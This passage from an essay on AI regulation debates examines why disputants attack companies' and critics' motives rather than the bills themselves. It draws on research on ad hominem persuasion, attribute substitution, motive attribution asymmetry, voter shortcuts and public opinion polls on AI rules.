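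But the experiment measured how listeners react, so it can't show that speakers choose accusations because they work. It also differed from a policy debate. The claims were invented or obscure, so participants had no earlier opinions to defend. The experiment presented the accusations as plain statements of fact, and nobody replied on the scientist's behalf. Participants also had little to go on except the scientist's word, so trusting a paid consultant less was partly sensible. The effect might be weaker for a bill that people can read for themselves.

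People object to crude personal attacks. But in two experiments described in *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a review of research on fallacies, participants judged an attack less unreasonable when it resembled a challenge to someone's authority. Attacks on AI executives' motives may seem more reasonable for the same reason, since executives often speak as experts. "Why should we trust him?" is sometimes a fair question about an expert, so listeners may not notice when it replaces an answer to his argument.

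### Answering an easier question

To judge whether a 60-day wait would do more good than harm, someone has to estimate the chance of a disaster, how much the wait would reduce it, and how much good the model would do in the meantime. Deciding whether Anthropic seems trustworthy is much easier. *Representativeness Revisited* (Kahneman and Frederick, 2002) uses the term "attribute substitution" for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. People who do this think they have answered the original question.

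In his Nobel lecture, Kahneman describes a strict test of the idea. Participants read a sketch of Tom W., a fictional graduate student who liked order and wrote rather dull prose with occasional corny puns. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each one. The second group had good reasons to give the sketch little weight. It came from dubious personality tests Tom had taken at school, and the fields that suited him best had relatively few students.

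The two groups' rankings were nevertheless almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. The group asked to judge probability seems to have judged resemblance instead, even though its members were psychology graduate students and should have known better.

Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect later answers. In another study that Kahneman describes, students said how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first. If AI disputes work similarly, a listener who has just heard an attack on Anthropic will rely more on feelings about the company when judging its bill.

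None of these experiments involved a law, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested a similar question in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and China. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would be national or international.

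The proposal's aim mattered most. People chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points, but they preferred governments to technology firms by only about 3. Americans favoured governments, while Brazilians slightly favoured the firms. Trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with whether people thought AI needed regulation.

This is evidence against the idea that people judge AI rules mainly by who writes them. However, the experiment showed each rule's aim and author side by side in a table, whereas someone following a real dispute may hear only about the author. It also named no company and covered AI in workplaces, policing and war rather than frontier models. And "safety" is a goal people can support without considering whether a rule would achieve it, so the 12-point gap doesn't show that they weighed the policy carefully.

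Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, and cared more about whether governments or firms made the rules. The investors, executives and officials who argue about AI regulation mostly belong to this group, so their disputes may give a misleading picture of how other people judge regulation.

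The second experiment, reported in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), was a June survey that asked 1,690 adults about a plan to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. Support was 69% when the question didn't mention Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed the plan, and 64% when it did. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%.

If the two groups were about the same size, chance alone could produce a gap of around 5 points, so the overall result is borderline. The Republican figures are less certain because they come from fewer people. Even if they are accurate, they suggest that most people kept the same view of the plan when they learned whose it was. A company's name might also have a different effect from Sanders's, since he is a politician with a party following.

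The rest of the survey shows that people can distrust the companies and still support rules. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought AI companies proposed rules mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public. Yet 89% wanted to make companies publish their safety test results. Even if the 11% who were opposed were all suspicious of the companies, about three-quarters of the suspicious group must have supported the rule.

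Anthropic had proposed similar requirements that month, so many of these people supported a policy while doubting the motives of a company that wanted it. But the question about publishing tests didn't mention who had proposed the idea, and some of them might have answered differently if it had.

Distrust may increase support for strict rules. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. This is only a correlation. Sacks, by contrast, uses distrust of Anthropic as a reason for lighter regulation.

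A better experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show everyone the same summary of the FRONTIER Act, tell different groups that Anthropic, OpenAI or a consumer group supported it, and name no supporter to another group. Some people could then read a criticism of the supporter, and others a criticism of a clause. This would show how much each kind of criticism changes support for an actual bill.

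### Thinking the worst of the other side

A debater may attack an opponent's motives because he sincerely thinks they are bad. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the parties got into political conflict. On a seven-point scale, people rating their own party put its love for its members at 4.5 and its hatred of the other party at 3.6. People rating the opposing party put love at 3.5 and hatred at 4.6. The pattern was the same among Democrats and Republicans.

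They found it among Israelis and Palestinians too, though Palestinians rated their own side's love and hatred almost equally. In another study of 498 Israelis, those who attributed more hatred to Palestinians tended to be less willing to negotiate, though the correlation was modest (−0.23).

A final experiment offered some Americans money for judging the other party accurately. Those offered money rated the other party's hatred lower (4.4, compared with 5.3 without the offer) and its love higher (4.7, compared with 3.9). The bias therefore isn't fixed, although some participants may have guessed that a kinder answer was more likely to earn the money.

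Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, repeated the comparison with two groups of more than 600 American partisans each and again found a large difference. People who felt more threatened by the other party judged its motives more harshly, but they didn't judge their own party's motives more favorably. The researchers measured the sense of threat and didn't create it, so they can't say whether it caused the harsher judgments or resulted from them. Someone who already believes that opponents are full of hatred will naturally find them threatening.

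Both sides of the AI debate have reason to feel threatened. Many supporters of regulation fear a catastrophe, while many opponents fear that China will take the lead or that one company will gain control of the technology. The theory predicts that each side will distrust the other's motives, as happened when Sacks called Anthropic's warnings fear-mongering and his critics pointed to his investments.

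The comparison is loose because people in the AI debate usually accuse each other of greed or ambition rather than hatred. The two sides don't match the political parties either, and no study cited here measured how supporters and opponents of AI regulation see one another. Some of their suspicions may also be correct. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, and they don't claim that every unflattering judgement is an error.

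### When a company's position is a good clue

Checking who supports a law can be a sensible way to save time. In 1988, Californians voted on five complicated and competing proposals to change car insurance. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. Those who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported often voted much like well-informed voters.

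Lupia's measure of knowledge was imperfect, partly because it gave people credit for some questions they left blank. Well-informed voters can also be wrong, so voting as they do doesn't guarantee a good law. Still, the shortcut makes sense because drivers wanted lower premiums, insurers wanted to protect their income, and most drivers understood this conflict. An insurer's support for a proposal was therefore useful evidence of how the proposal would affect premiums.

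Voters can learn more about a law from a company's opposition when the company treats good and bad laws very differently. Suppose half of all proposed insurance laws would help drivers, and insurers fight 80% of the helpful laws but only 30% of the harmful ones. If a voter knows only that insurers oppose a law, the chance that it is helpful is 73%. Now suppose half of all proposed AI laws are good, and an AI company fights 50% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Its opposition raises the chance that a law is good from 50% to only 56%.

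AI is probably closer to the second case, because the companies disagree with each other. Anthropic was the only major laboratory to endorse SB 53, and Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have funded opposing political groups. A voter can't follow or oppose "the industry" when its members want different things. Anthropic's support for a rule might mean that the rule is useful, that it hurts competitors more than it hurts Anthropic, or both.

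Even when companies in an industry agree about a regulation, their position may be a poor guide to whether it would benefit the public. Lower insurance premiums mostly move money from insurers to drivers, so what hurts one group tends to help the other. But a long wait before release could hurt both AI companies and their customers. Google, Meta and OpenAI all objected to SB 1047, which suggested that the bill would hurt them but didn't show that the public would gain more than the companies lost.

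A voter could get a better clue from a group that has studied the bill, earns nothing from AI and shares the voter's priorities. If two companies both support testing but disagree about who should choose the testers, that disagreement also shows the voter a clause worth reading.

Shortcuts better explain why listeners ask about motives than why leading speakers do. Sacks had worked on AI policy in the White House, and Amodei had spent weeks studying SB 1047, so neither had to judge a bill by a rival's interests instead of its contents. They may still have mentioned motives because they knew their audience would find the information useful.

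### Popular rules and unpopular companies

Opponents of AI regulation have another reason to talk about the companies. The public likes the rules much more than it trusts the companies. In a September poll of 2,140 adults, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% thought AI was moving too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too fast".

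This concern predates Coxon's resignation, which came two weeks before the poll. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63% in February.

Someone can dislike the speed of AI without wanting a law, so survey questions about regulation itself are more useful. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey published about six months before the November elections, nearly two-thirds of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Miami Herald. That included 53% of Republicans and 43% of people who expected AI's effects to be very positive.

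Specific measures are also popular. In Verasight's June survey, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems and about 80% wanted the government to be able to block a risky one.

Questions like these can exaggerate support because they leave out the drawbacks of a rule. A Fox News poll from December 2025 did better by having voters choose between developing AI carefully and advancing quickly to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% still chose the careful approach. But they disagreed about who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

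When Verasight asked whether people trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Support for regulation is broad, but it could therefore weaken once people hear more about the drawbacks of a particular bill.

Only 11% of Americans currently agree that AI companies shouldn't have to publish their safety tests. A politician who says that Anthropic wants rules for its own benefit will find a far larger audience. An opponent of regulation could therefore reasonably prefer to argue about the company's motives, but this is an inference from the polls, which don't show why anyone chose a particular argument.

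Attacking a company also makes it easier to form alliances. Sacks wants light regulation, while the consumer group Public Citizen wants much stricter rules and accuses AI companies of massive lobbying and setting up "phony 'coalitions'". Both could agree that the companies shouldn't write their own rules, but would disagree about almost any bill that set out specific rules. A campaign that needs both kinds of supporter has an incentive to keep talking about the company.

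Advertisements against Alex Bores attacked his old job at Palantir rather than his RAISE Act, which fits the popularity explanation. But campaigns usually attack an opponent wherever he seems weakest, so this isn't strong evidence of a problem specific to AI.

Other evidence counts against the explanation. President Trump has openly opposed slowing AI down because of competition with China, even though most adults disapprove of how he handles AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) puts the figure at 67%. Sacks has also argued openly against an approval agency. Supporters of regulation attack motives too, though popularity alone would give them little reason to. The bias about opponents explains that better.

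### Explaining the critics by their motives

Explaining why critics attack a company's motives can easily become an attack on the critics' motives. A supporter of regulation might say that Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering only because safety rules are popular. That attacks Sacks's motives, just as Sacks attacked Anthropic's, and doesn't answer his argument that testing would create long queues.

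Studying why a debate drifts towards motives doesn't require rejecting anyone's argument. Whether testing would create queues, for example, depends on how many testers an agency has and how long each test takes, whatever the motives of the person raising the concern. C. S. Lewis advised showing that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. Similarly, people should ask whether an accusation matters to the rule under discussion before trying to explain why someone made it. If it does matter, as when a company supplies the only safety data, the critic hasn't changed the subject and there may be nothing to explain.

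Barnes and colleagues found that accusations about money persuade people on average, but their experiments can't show why a particular person makes one. Gavin Baker may have repeated the story about Amodei's boast because he believed it.

People may also choose whichever explanation makes the other side look worse. A supporter of regulation may assume that Sacks attacks Anthropic to avoid an unpopular subject, but that Public Citizen attacks it because a company's record is a useful clue. An opponent may assume the reverse. Waytz and colleagues found much the same habit in Democrats and Republicans. One way to catch it is to ask whether the explanation would still seem convincing if one's own side had made the accusation.

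Even with that precaution, these explanations may affect how people judge the arguments. Someone who learns that opponents of regulation have a reason to change the subject may take Sacks's warning about queues less seriously, just as participants trusted Dr. Martinez's claim less after hearing about his consulting work.
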